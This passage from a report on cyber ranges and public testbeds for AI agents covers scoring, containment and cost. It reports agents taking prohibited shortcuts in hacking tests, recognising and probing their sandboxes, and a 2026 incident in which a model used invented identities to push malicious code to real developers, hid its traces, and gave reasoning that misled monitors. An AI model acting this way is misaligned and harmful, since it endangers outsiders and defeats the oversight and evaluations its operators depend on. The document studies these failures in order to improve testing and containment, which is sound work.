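These effects are large, but the conditions helped the defenders. Each MHBench session lasted only an hour, so a defender could keep the attacker from capturing anything just by delaying it. A defender with full control of every machine also knew far more about the network than the attacker did. Several of the researchers work for the company that supplied the professional exercises, and that company would benefit from demand for more elaborate ranges.

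The results for a smaller model, alias2-mini, depended heavily on the scenario. It captured no flags as an attacker on MHBench, but it defended there as well as the much stronger Opus 4.6 and finished its first round of protections in three to five minutes, compared with four to 15 for Opus 4.6. On the company network, it noticed the attacker in a tenth of the time Opus 4.6 took. But it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took 11 machines, the same number as with no defender.

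Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that dynamic ranges will not saturate as static ones do, because better models will improve both attack and defence. Earlier research they cite offers some support. In contests where models attacked and defended at the same time, neither side had a statistically significant advantage.

The drawback is that the score then measures the gap between two models. If next year's attacker captures half the machines, as this year's did, both sides may have improved a lot or not at all. Operators could solve this by keeping one defender unchanged for a year or two. When that defender became too easy to beat, they could test the same attackers against both it and its replacement, which would show how the two sets of scores compare.

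### When defence costs more than the attack

Counting captured machines also leaves out the harm a defender can do. A defender could prevent every capture by switching off all 50 machines, but then nobody at the imitation company could work.

Nyberg and colleagues included this drawback in their study on Crate, the Swedish defence range. They built a network of 37 machines that imitated an organization handling maintenance, spare parts and salaries. An automated attacker spent two hours trying to capture machines, while simulated employees exchanged emails and opened files. Every 30 seconds, the defender could shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network, or wait.

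Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity (keeping data unaltered) and availability. The cost at each moment was:

cost = confidentiality + integrity of every captured machine + availability of every machine shut down

The penalty for disconnecting a machine was half the penalty for shutting it down. The file server was rated 2 for confidentiality, 2 for integrity and 4 for availability. Losing it to the attacker carried a penalty of 4, and so did shutting it down, so a defender that shut it down because of a false alarm was penalized as much as one that let the attacker take it.

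The researchers compared a simple rule that reacted to every alert about a machine with two agents that had learned by trial and error in a simulation. These agents were small specialized programs, not language models. Five people experienced in analysing logs did the same task. The table gives average scores with simulated employees present, and lower scores are better. The "focused" attacker ignored machines off its fastest route, while the "exploring" attacker chose more randomly.

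| Defender | Focused attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained on perfect alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained on imperfect alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the focused attacker, doing nothing resulted in less total damage than using any automated defender, and about the same as using human defenders. The attacker captured few valuable machines, so unnecessary shutdowns did more damage than the attack. Against the exploring attacker, only the human defenders and the agent trained on imperfect alerts improved on doing nothing. The comparison with humans is rough because only three people faced the focused attacker and two faced the exploring one.

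Adding the simulated employees raised the cost of the agent trained on perfect alerts from 6,307 to 13,205 against the focused attacker, mainly because their ordinary work set off false alarms. Testing on a network without them would have understated this agent's cost by about half.

### From simulation to emulation

Nyberg and colleagues trained their agents in a simulation because learning in real time on virtual machines would have taken too long. The agents practised on two million simulated moves, then ran in Crate without further training.

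Differences in the alerts probably caused much of the agents' loss in performance when they moved from the simulation to Crate. In the simulation, the defender sees the attacker's steps directly, but on Crate it sees only logs, in which a legitimate administrator can look like an intruder. The researchers trained a second agent with 1% false alarms and 1% missed attacks for each kind of attack step, which cut the cost on Crate by 56% against the focused attacker and by 40% against the exploring one. The reduction roughly indicates how much harm training on perfect alerts had done. It doesn't capture the whole loss, because even the second agent trained on cleaner alerts than it received on Crate, where the false-alarm rate with employees present was 3.3%.

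Other differences were accidental. The researchers meant to let defenders expel the attacker completely, as they could in the simulation. But the machine where the attacker started had no monitoring software, so defenders could not see what happened there or shut it down. One kind of attack step also never appeared in the defenders' data.

A more dangerous fault made the defenders look better than they were. For several rounds the automated attacker did not work properly, and the researchers thought their agents were blocking it. They discovered the problem only when they tested a defender that did nothing and it also performed very well. After that, they ran the attacker alone at the start of each day to confirm that it could still succeed. This check takes one test slot a day and would be useful on almost any range with an automated opponent.

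Hürten and colleagues built their Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym to narrow the gap by letting agents train on an emulated network. The gym uses containers, which isolate programs with less overhead than full virtual machines, so several copies can run in parallel. The example network has five ordinary users, two machines the attacker already controls, and a protected inner section with web and file servers.

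So far, however, the published experiments concern the intrusion detector described in an earlier section, and learning agents remain a future use. The detector's performance collapsed when the traffic changed. An agent trained on one emulated network might also do worse on different traffic, but the experiments don't measure by how much. Even on data like its training data, the detector did worse when attacks were rare. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.85 to 0.88 on recordings with many attacks and 0.74 to 0.78 on recordings with few.

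### When agents take prohibited shortcuts

A range score can also mislead if the agent reaches the goal in a way the test does not allow. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how often this happens in AISI's hacking tests. AISI counted an action as cheating if the agent used it as a shortcut to the goal and it was outside the task's scope or broke the task's explicit rules. Examples include searching the internet for a published solution, attacking the computer that runs the test, and probing the scoring software for the answer.

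All five models in the study tried this, although nobody had prompted them to. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives these rates from 475 attempts per model:

| Model | Attempts with a prohibited shortcut | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |

Claude Mythos Preview was the fifth model. The ranking of OpenAI's three models may be due to chance, because the highest and lowest differ by only about 13 attempts out of 475.

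AISI used another language model as a monitor to read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning, and label both individual actions and the attempt as a whole. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, and checked it against examples people had found by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor can still miss shortcuts.

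The rates count both successful and failed attempts to take a shortcut. AISI staff also read the records behind the institute's published results, and to their knowledge no undetected shortcut has inflated those results. The rates come from tasks with hidden flags, so they may not apply to The Last Ones, where a single attempt is much longer and gives an agent more chances to take shortcuts.

Asking the agent is not a reliable alternative. Models did not consistently admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the shortcut. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

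AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it took shortcuts. According to a NIST web page, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of standard tests and found that more capable models generally cheated more. The two findings are compatible because a shortcut is the only way to succeed at an impossible task, while a stronger model can often solve an ordinary task without a shortcut and so has less need for one.

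Builders' mistakes can make a range's tasks impossible, as the previous section showed. In one AISI test on a range with such a mistake, the agent ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. A broken range may therefore also make an agent look more inclined to break rules than it would be on a working one.

Shortcuts are harder to define on ranges without a planned solution, because testers can't identify them by comparing an attack with an intended route. The purpose of the test on Zero Energy was to find a weakness that the builders had overlooked. Attacking an overlooked flaw in the company's file server should therefore count as success, but attacking the software that runs the virtual machines should not. Testers have to set this boundary before the test.

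### Agents that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness can also distort a range's results. An agent that follows every rule may still behave differently than it would in a real company if it recognizes that this one is simulated.

AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform to test how much the agent could learn about its surroundings. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, according to a summary AISI published in April 2026. This is clear evidence that an agent can discover a sandbox's purpose by investigating it. It does not show how often agents investigate unprompted, or whether they act differently afterwards.

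Claude 4.6's awareness of being tested undermined Apollo Research's tests of the model, as the first section mentioned. Those tests examined whether a model would misbehave, whereas many range tests measure whether it can complete an attack that the testers have told it to carry out. An agent given such instructions has less reason to change its conduct when it recognizes a range, though it could still deliberately underperform or take risks that it would avoid on a live network.

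In a July 2026 exercise, agents acted against real people and organizations. When AISI later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested. These models may have better judgement, or they may have behaved well because they suspected a test, and the lower attack rate alone doesn't show which.

AISI's reports on The Last Ones from April to July 2026 give completions and average steps, but not how often agents recognized the range as artificial. AISI could easily count the times agents wrote that it was, but the count would be a minimum, because a model could recognize a range without writing so. The shortcut study found that models often acted without writing down their reasons, and Claude Opus 4.7 decided for itself how much reasoning to write for each action.

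An experiment can test more directly whether recognizing a test changes agents' behaviour. In the imitation company, the laboratory could keep the task and machines the same but run two versions, one in which all 38 staff accounts were created in the same minute and the mailboxes are empty, and another with varied dates and years of old mail. If agents broke more rules in the second version, they had probably been holding back in the first because of the obvious signs of a test. If they behaved the same in both, recognizing a test might not affect them, or they might have recognized both versions from clues that the builders had missed.

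## Can a range be realistic and still contain the agent being tested?

A range can combine realism with containment only up to a point. Office workers use the open internet all day, so a range that cuts an AI agent off from it is less realistic. If the range stays connected, the agent's mistakes can reach real people. In July 2026, AISI left the connection on, and agents assigned to attack a simulated network also tried to deceive real software developers.

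Most cyber ranges accept the loss of realism. The National Cyber Range, for instance, isolates every event and cleans the equipment afterwards. Isolation works well for malware and intrusion detectors, which seldom need anything from outside, but agents often do. An agent working in the 50-machine imitation company might have to check a supplier's prices or download a program that opens an unusual file. Without the internet, it may fail a task it would finish easily in a real office. An agent playing the attacker has the same problem, because real intruders look things up and download tools. Testing it offline may therefore make it seem less dangerous than it is.

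### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of an existing cyber range with a new one, in which AISI tested seven models over a total of 122 runs. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. Both choices were common in such tests.

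Most runs went as intended, but in ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organizations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in about one run in five. The five other models averaged only about nine runs each, too few to rule out the same behavior in any of them.

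In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

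One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these, which spoiled the test and put outsiders at risk. Staff can reset a range between runs but can't reset somebody else's website, so some later runs began with help that earlier ones did not have.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice it until the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

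AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. A maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside a sealed environment. AISI acknowledged that several cases narrowly avoided harm and depended on people being vigilant. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It also began checking old tests for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

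The agents reached the outside world through a connection that AISI had given them, so stronger virtual machines would not have stopped them. The existing virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent attacked those systems or tried to break out of the sandbox.

### Why the agents went outside the test

The agents were trying to solve the challenge and kept looking for new routes when the obvious ones failed. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. They had no instructions against it either, because AISI had not thought these necessary for models that developers had trained to behave well.

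Mistakes in the set-up made this worse. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. An impossible task probably encourages an agent to break rules, but this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents also broke them when they had everything they needed.

AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time, so it relied on general security alerts. It had also judged the risk of an open connection acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. By then it was using detailed network controls in all its other evaluations.

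The open connection was the only cause without which none of the harm could have happened. On a sealed range, a persistent agent with a badly written task would have wasted computing time and produced a misleading score, but it could not have contacted a stranger.

### Replaying the incident

During the original run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggests that it took them for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether better information would have stopped it. They worked at AISI and published their findings in October. Their method had four steps:

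1. They took the summary of earlier work from which the agent would continue, at the point just before it submitted the malicious code.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program invented the responses of tools and websites, so nothing reached the real internet.
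4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within scope and whether it would harm a real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section explicitly forbidding the attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

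A direct prohibition stopped most attacks, whereas evidence that the target was real stopped none. Testers should state what is off limits, but a failure rate of about 12% is far too high to rely on the instruction alone. The rate might be lower if the prohibition were in the original instructions, where testers would normally put it.

Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested.

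Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at how models justified the claim that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5, for example, concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human developers use such assistants too, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think a tendency to complete tasks probably drives it, but they had too little information about the model's training to be confident of the cause.

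Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day. The analysis confirmed that Mythos 5 had affected real people and organizations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

### The same behaviour in 100 invented scenarios

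To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 other scenarios, all fully simulated. In each, a model had a hacking challenge with a clearly defined target and a record of failed attempts, and could try to reach the target by attacking an unrelated outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

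| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

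GPT-5.5's zero rate is only limited reassurance, because a model that holds back mainly for practical reasons may attack when doing so is easier. The newer Anthropic models' low rates may partly reflect the evaluation awareness mentioned in the previous section. These models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, while Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs.

AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this awareness or better training explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anyone running a range would be safer assuming that a model that behaves well in a simulation might not do so on a live connection.

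### When isolation fails

Disconnecting a range removes this danger only if the disconnection works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other people's systems. In all four, Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

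The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It didn't discover the fourth, which happened in January, until August 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found nothing else as serious. A precaution that takes much less work is to have a script inside the range try to reach an outside address before every run, and cancel the run if the script succeeds.

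OpenAI reported a similar failure in tests by Irregular. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the model broke into the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that some of the company's environments had unintended internet access. The model's mistake was understandable, since the site had the name of its assigned target. Telling an agent that everything around it is simulated can make a containment failure more dangerous, because the agent has less reason to hold back. Builders can at least give their fictional companies names that nobody can register.

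Agents can also escape through a service that testers deliberately provide. In another OpenAI test, the models had no direct internet access but could use a service that fetched software packages. Unlike AISI's agents, they broke through a barrier, using a weakness in that service to reach another company's live systems, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains.

### Five ways to handle the connection

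Builders can choose among several designs between a sealed range and an open one, and can combine them.

| Design | What it costs in realism | What it costs in upkeep | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | The agent can't use any outside information or service | Little, apart from checking that the range is still sealed | A misconfiguration connects it |
| Recorded copies of websites | Pages are out of date, and the agent can't log in, post or order anything | Staff have to record the pages again regularly | The agent needs a page that nobody recorded |
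| Imitation internet | Services behave somewhat differently from the real ones | High, because staff build and update each service | The agent recognizes the imitation |
| Approved destinations only | Approved sites are real, but the rest of the internet is missing | Staff review the list as tasks and sites change | An approved site lets the agent affect outsiders |
| Open connection with live monitoring | Very little, unless the monitor blocks legitimate work | High, because people or software must watch every run | The monitor misses an action or reacts too late |

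Recorded copies suit tasks that only involve reading. In the imitation company, an agent could look up prices on a copy of the supplier's website, and every model would see the same prices, which makes results easier to compare. But the copies go stale, as Lincoln Laboratory's did. A model's training covers much of the web, so it may detect that something is off if every news site stops updating on the same day.

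The agent needs a service that responds when it places an order or writes to the supplier. An imitation internet can provide one and let testers see how far an agent would go. If the agent invents three identities to pressure the supplier's sales manager, the testers learn something important without anyone getting hurt.

The 100 scenarios give some idea of whether such an imitation convinces models. In a majority of runs, most models considered whether services such as GitHub were simulated, but all except GPT-6 Astra more often stated that they were real. In one run, Mythos 5 decided that it had reached the real GitHub because the site's security certificate looked genuine. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fake, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the others.

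These figures may not apply to a good cyber range. In the scenarios, a language model invented every response, and it could easily contradict itself over a long run. A range that runs real mail and code-hosting software should produce fewer contradictions. But each new OpenAI model in the study recognized the simulation more often than the one before, so builders will probably have to keep making their ranges more realistic.

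Restricting the agent to approved sites is less work than imitating them, but the restrictions also have to cover what the agent may do on each site. A list of approved sites could easily have included GitHub, since AISI wanted its agents to download tools and GitHub is an obvious place to get them. The agent might be allowed to download a program, for example, but not to create an account, upload a file or write to anyone. Staff could instead copy approved programs into a store inside the range, but they would have to secure that store as carefully as the rest of the boundary.

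### Watching the agent while it works

Live monitoring is the only one of these measures that can stop an agent on an open connection from doing something the builders did not foresee. It might have shortened AISI's three-day delay to minutes. But a message to a stranger can't be taken back, so the monitor has to check such actions before they happen, which slows the agent down. An alarm raised afterwards can only limit further damage.

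A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may also be misled by a bad argument. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's invalid reasoning appeared to justify it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Simple rules about actions are less vulnerable to such arguments. A rule that stops the run whenever an agent tries to create an account on an outside website works whether or not the agent identifies the website as real.

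After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October AISI had tightened its control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, with help from the NCSC. It could then resume most testing. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and AISI is adding checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route.

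Anthropic also paused outside testing after its own incidents. Its new controls include written limits for the agent, technical checks that the sandbox is isolated, and systems that can stop a test before the agent takes an unauthorized action, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. These controls cover different failures, so a mistake in one won't necessarily expose outsiders.

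The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) likewise warns against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends giving agents passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. In the imitation company, staff could start a harmless trial run, cut the connection without warning and measure how long the agent can still send messages afterward.

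## Which lessons carry over to a public testbed for AI agents?

The lessons from cyber ranges about staff, upkeep and realism apply to a testbed for AI agents with few changes. The cost of a range event is a poor guide to the cost of a test environment, because software is cheap to copy and agents can use one environment thousands of times. At the National Cyber Range's average of $339,000 per event, 500 environments would cost about $170 million. With plausible assumptions about reuse and automation, they might cost about $26 million. Under those assumptions, the testbed's permanent staff would cost slightly more over five years than building and renewing the environments.

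An environment here means an imitation workplace, website or network where an agent can act, including the tools it may use. A task is one assignment in that environment, with a way to score the result.

### Places to use AI and places to test it

Governments have set up several places where officials can use AI, but few where anyone can test how an agent behaves. People often call both "sandboxes". Both need models, computing power and data protection, but testing an agent also requires a simulated environment, tasks, and a way to judge what the agent did.

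*Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022), an early proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists with the Institute for Progress, proposed that NIST test AI systems that US agencies buy to serve the public, such as a program that finds people likely to qualify for benefits. Each agency would describe the system's purpose, makers and training data. A team including engineers, lawyers, economists and anthropologists would then choose suitable tests and write a report card on the results, likely malfunctions and ways to monitor the system in use.

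Huang wanted separate tests for each system because performance depends on the setting. For example, AI devices that accurately detected collapsed lungs at one hospital did worse at another with different patients. But Huang's proposal includes no budget, and the National Cyber Range's record suggests that designing a new test for every customer is expensive.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025) required the Pentagon to create a task force on AI sandbox environments by 1 April 2026. Its duties are mainly coordination:

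- listing what different parts of the military need from a sandbox;
- making an inventory of existing sandboxes and matching them to those needs;
- saving money through shared licences and contracts;
- simplifying security approvals;
- writing guidance for users.

The section lists evaluation as one use of a sandbox, but it provides no money and orders no new test facility. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, praise the section's emphasis on letting ordinary staff try AI and fail safely, but note that it gives little detail on how a successful experiment would move into real use. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, groups the section with the act's measures for adopting AI rather than its safety measures.

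The task force had to brief congressional committees by 1 August 2026. The Pentagon appears to have published nothing about the task force's work, and the law doesn't require it to. The similarly named GenAI.mil Task Force is a separate group, which the Pentagon's digital and AI office set up for 180 days to place AI experts in military units, as Collins (2026) reported in May. GenAI.mil is a portal where military staff use commercial models. It already offered Gemini, and added Grok and ChatGPT in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

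A neighbouring section, 1533, requires a Pentagon team to write a common framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that "major" covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research. The team will need somewhere to run its tests, but Section 1534 doesn't require the sandbox task force to provide it.

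MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, offers agencies computing power through its Federal AI Sandbox in Virginia. MITRE's *Pioneering the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 248 Nvidia H100 AI chips and applications such as weather modelling, imagery analysis and simpler benefits systems. Agencies can train and evaluate models there, but to test an office agent they would still have to supply an imitation office.

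The closest British equivalent to an agent testbed is AISI's collection of cyber ranges, but these mainly test hacking. The partly EU-funded ACTING platform links ranges for training people. Its booking system might suit agents too, but its exercises would need new goals and scoring.

Other American proposals focus more on measuring AI than on providing places to test agents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* calls for a federally coordinated hub to compare models before the Pentagon buys them. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Young and Cantwell, would establish standards, metrics and evaluation tools for AI.

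### How agent tests differ from range events

Agent tests need far more repetition. The National Cyber Range supported 20 events in fiscal 2014, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. A single comparison of two agents can take hundreds of runs, because the same agent may succeed one day and fail the next. A standard formula gives the number of attempts each agent needs:

attempts = 7.84 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

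Here p₁ and p₂ are the agents' true success rates. The constant 7.84 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does. For success rates of 60% and 70%, each agent needs about 353 independent attempts, so a comparison of ten agents needs about 3,500.

AI laboratories can run more than 10,000 copies of a software environment at once, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). Such numbers would be much harder to reach with physical equipment or human participants.

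A testbed for agents also has to copy more kinds of places than a network range does, including shops, offices and software projects. Engineers can install an ordinary mail server on a range, but they can't install Airbnb, which runs on its owner's computers, so they have to write an imitation with plausible listings, prices and search filters. Scoring the agent is easy if the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat, but hard if it is to negotiate fairly with a landlord.

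The builders of a public testbed would need to negotiate licences as well as write software, because some companies resist AI agents or automated copying. Amazon blocks most AI agents and has sued Perplexity over a shopping agent, while Google has limited automated copying from products such as Gmail. Other companies work with AI laboratories.

Simulated people may cost less in a testbed for agents than in a cyber range. Each of the 38 virtual employees in the range's imitation company needs a computer that an attacker can break into. If an office agent only exchanges messages with its simulated colleagues, language models can write the replies, and the colleagues don't need computers of their own. But someone still has to compare them with real colleagues.

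Publishing the tasks is riskier than it is for most tests of fixed software, because the solutions can end up in a later model's training data. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't stop agents from practicing on similar ones, because developers buy large numbers of environments for training. A high score may then reflect real skill with familiar office programs but be weaker evidence of how the agent will handle unfamiliar ones.

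### What AI laboratories pay for environments

Developers use environments mostly for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training strengthens the approaches that scored well. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories. One employee at an environment company estimated that demand for training environments was 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks.

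| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

These figures are rough. The $300,000 comes from one interviewee. Barber and Denain took the $20,000 from SemiAnalysis, which published Kourabi and Patel's article, so the two articles aren't independent evidence. Some interviewees sell environments and may have reasons to quote high prices.

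The $300,000 product copy costs almost as much as an average event on the National Cyber Range, but this is a coincidence. The price of an event covers a share of the range's staff and equipment for a limited time. The copy can support hundreds of tasks and run many times, and its buyer has to pay separately for the computers.

Kourabi and Patel report that more than 35 companies sell environments, and that nearly all are young firms with fewer than 20 employees. Investors are still funding them. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reported that Bespoke's backers included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A public buyer could benefit from the competition, but it should obtain the source code and the right to change it, in case a small supplier closes or an investor with an interest in the results gains influence.

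### Do the lessons transfer?

Paying for upkeep from the start matters at least as much for an agent testbed as for a cyber range. An agent testbed can rent computers, so it may avoid hardware refits like the National Cyber Range's, but its tests can quickly become too easy. AISI's hardest range took five months to build and lasted one generation of OpenAI's models. According to Barber and Denain, developers might discard a training task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A test can remain useful above that level, but it also loses value as scores approach 100%.

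An environment can last longer than its tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies and reuses them for later models. Operators of a public testbed should therefore budget separately for new tasks and for changes to the software around them. They also need time to learn how fast each goes out of date. The first testing lesson Christensen presented from the National Cyber Range was "Start Small and Grow." Operators could follow it by opening with 20 environments and ordering the other 480 after a year of use.

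A public testbed for AI agents would need to pay for staff, much as cyber ranges do. Builders told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Posts can also stay empty after they are created. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reported that the office for responsible military AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. If a testbed had machines for 500 environments but only three people to check them, faulty tests could easily go unnoticed.

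Section 1507 of the 2026 defence act stops the Pentagon from eliminating certain red teams and cyber assessment units unless it first gives Congress a specified certification. Similar protection would suit a testbed's staff, whose work is less visible than its hardware.

Checking for realism is even more important for agents than for most systems on a range, because agents look for shortcuts. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that a key measure of quality is resistance to "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. One laboratory researcher complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful. Saving money on task quality can waste more in training, where the company Mechanize estimates that each task uses about $2,400 of computing.

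For programming tasks, software can do much of the basic checking. Kourabi and Patel describe how the benchmark SWE-rebench builds tasks from real changes to public code:

1. Software selects changes that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests.
2. A language model reads the project's files and writes instructions for installing it.
3. The tests run on the old code, and at least one must fail.
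4. The tests run again after the known solution, and all those that failed must pass, without breaking any others.

Less than 5% of the candidates became tasks (21,336 of about 450,000). The checks show that a task has a working solution, but not that its tests reject every incorrect solution or that the task resembles a programmer's everyday work.

A simulated office needs additional checks. People could first solve a task without seeing the answer, to show that it is possible. Employees from a real firm could then spend a day in the simulated office and list what is missing. The best check would compare an agent's mistakes there with its mistakes in a real job. Governments are well placed to do this where they already use agents. Stanley (2026), testifying for the Pentagon, said no private company could replicate the Pentagon's combination of large-scale operational data, real constraints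 and live environments for testing. But much of that data is sensitive, so the testbed may have to use invented records with similar patterns.

Open rationing of scarce resources also carries over, but an agent testbed would run short of different things than a cyber range. The DoD Inspector General's *DoD Cyber Range Capabilities Not Fully Developed to Meet Increasing Demand* (2015) found that four military ranges lacked the capability and capacity to meet growing demand. An agent testbed can start more copies of an environment much more easily than a range can add secure rooms. Its scarce resources would be expert staff, closely supervised runs, and tests that developers have not already seen.

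Repeated submissions can inflate scores even on a secret test. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 secret tasks. If its developer submits it 100 times and publishes only the best result, chance alone will raise that score to about 62%, assuming the attempts are independent. The testbed's operators should limit submissions and publish how many each developer made, who got priority, and how long everyone else waited.

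Reusing components is the lesson that carries over most easily. Builders can combine a chat program, a browser and a code editor to simulate a programming job, then use the same chat program in a simulated shop. A common format makes this easier. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic requires its suppliers to use particular sandbox frameworks for most kinds of environment.

As on a cyber range, familiarity can inflate scores, so a testbed should also add a few completely new environments each year.

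### What would 500 environments cost?

The simplest estimate treats every environment as a separate event on the National Cyber Range:

500 × $339,000 = $169.5 million

This assumes that staff make each environment for one purpose and never reuse any of it. The range's figure also leaves out the cost of building the range, and all the estimates here leave out the cost of running the models.

Three invented but plausible assumptions change the result:

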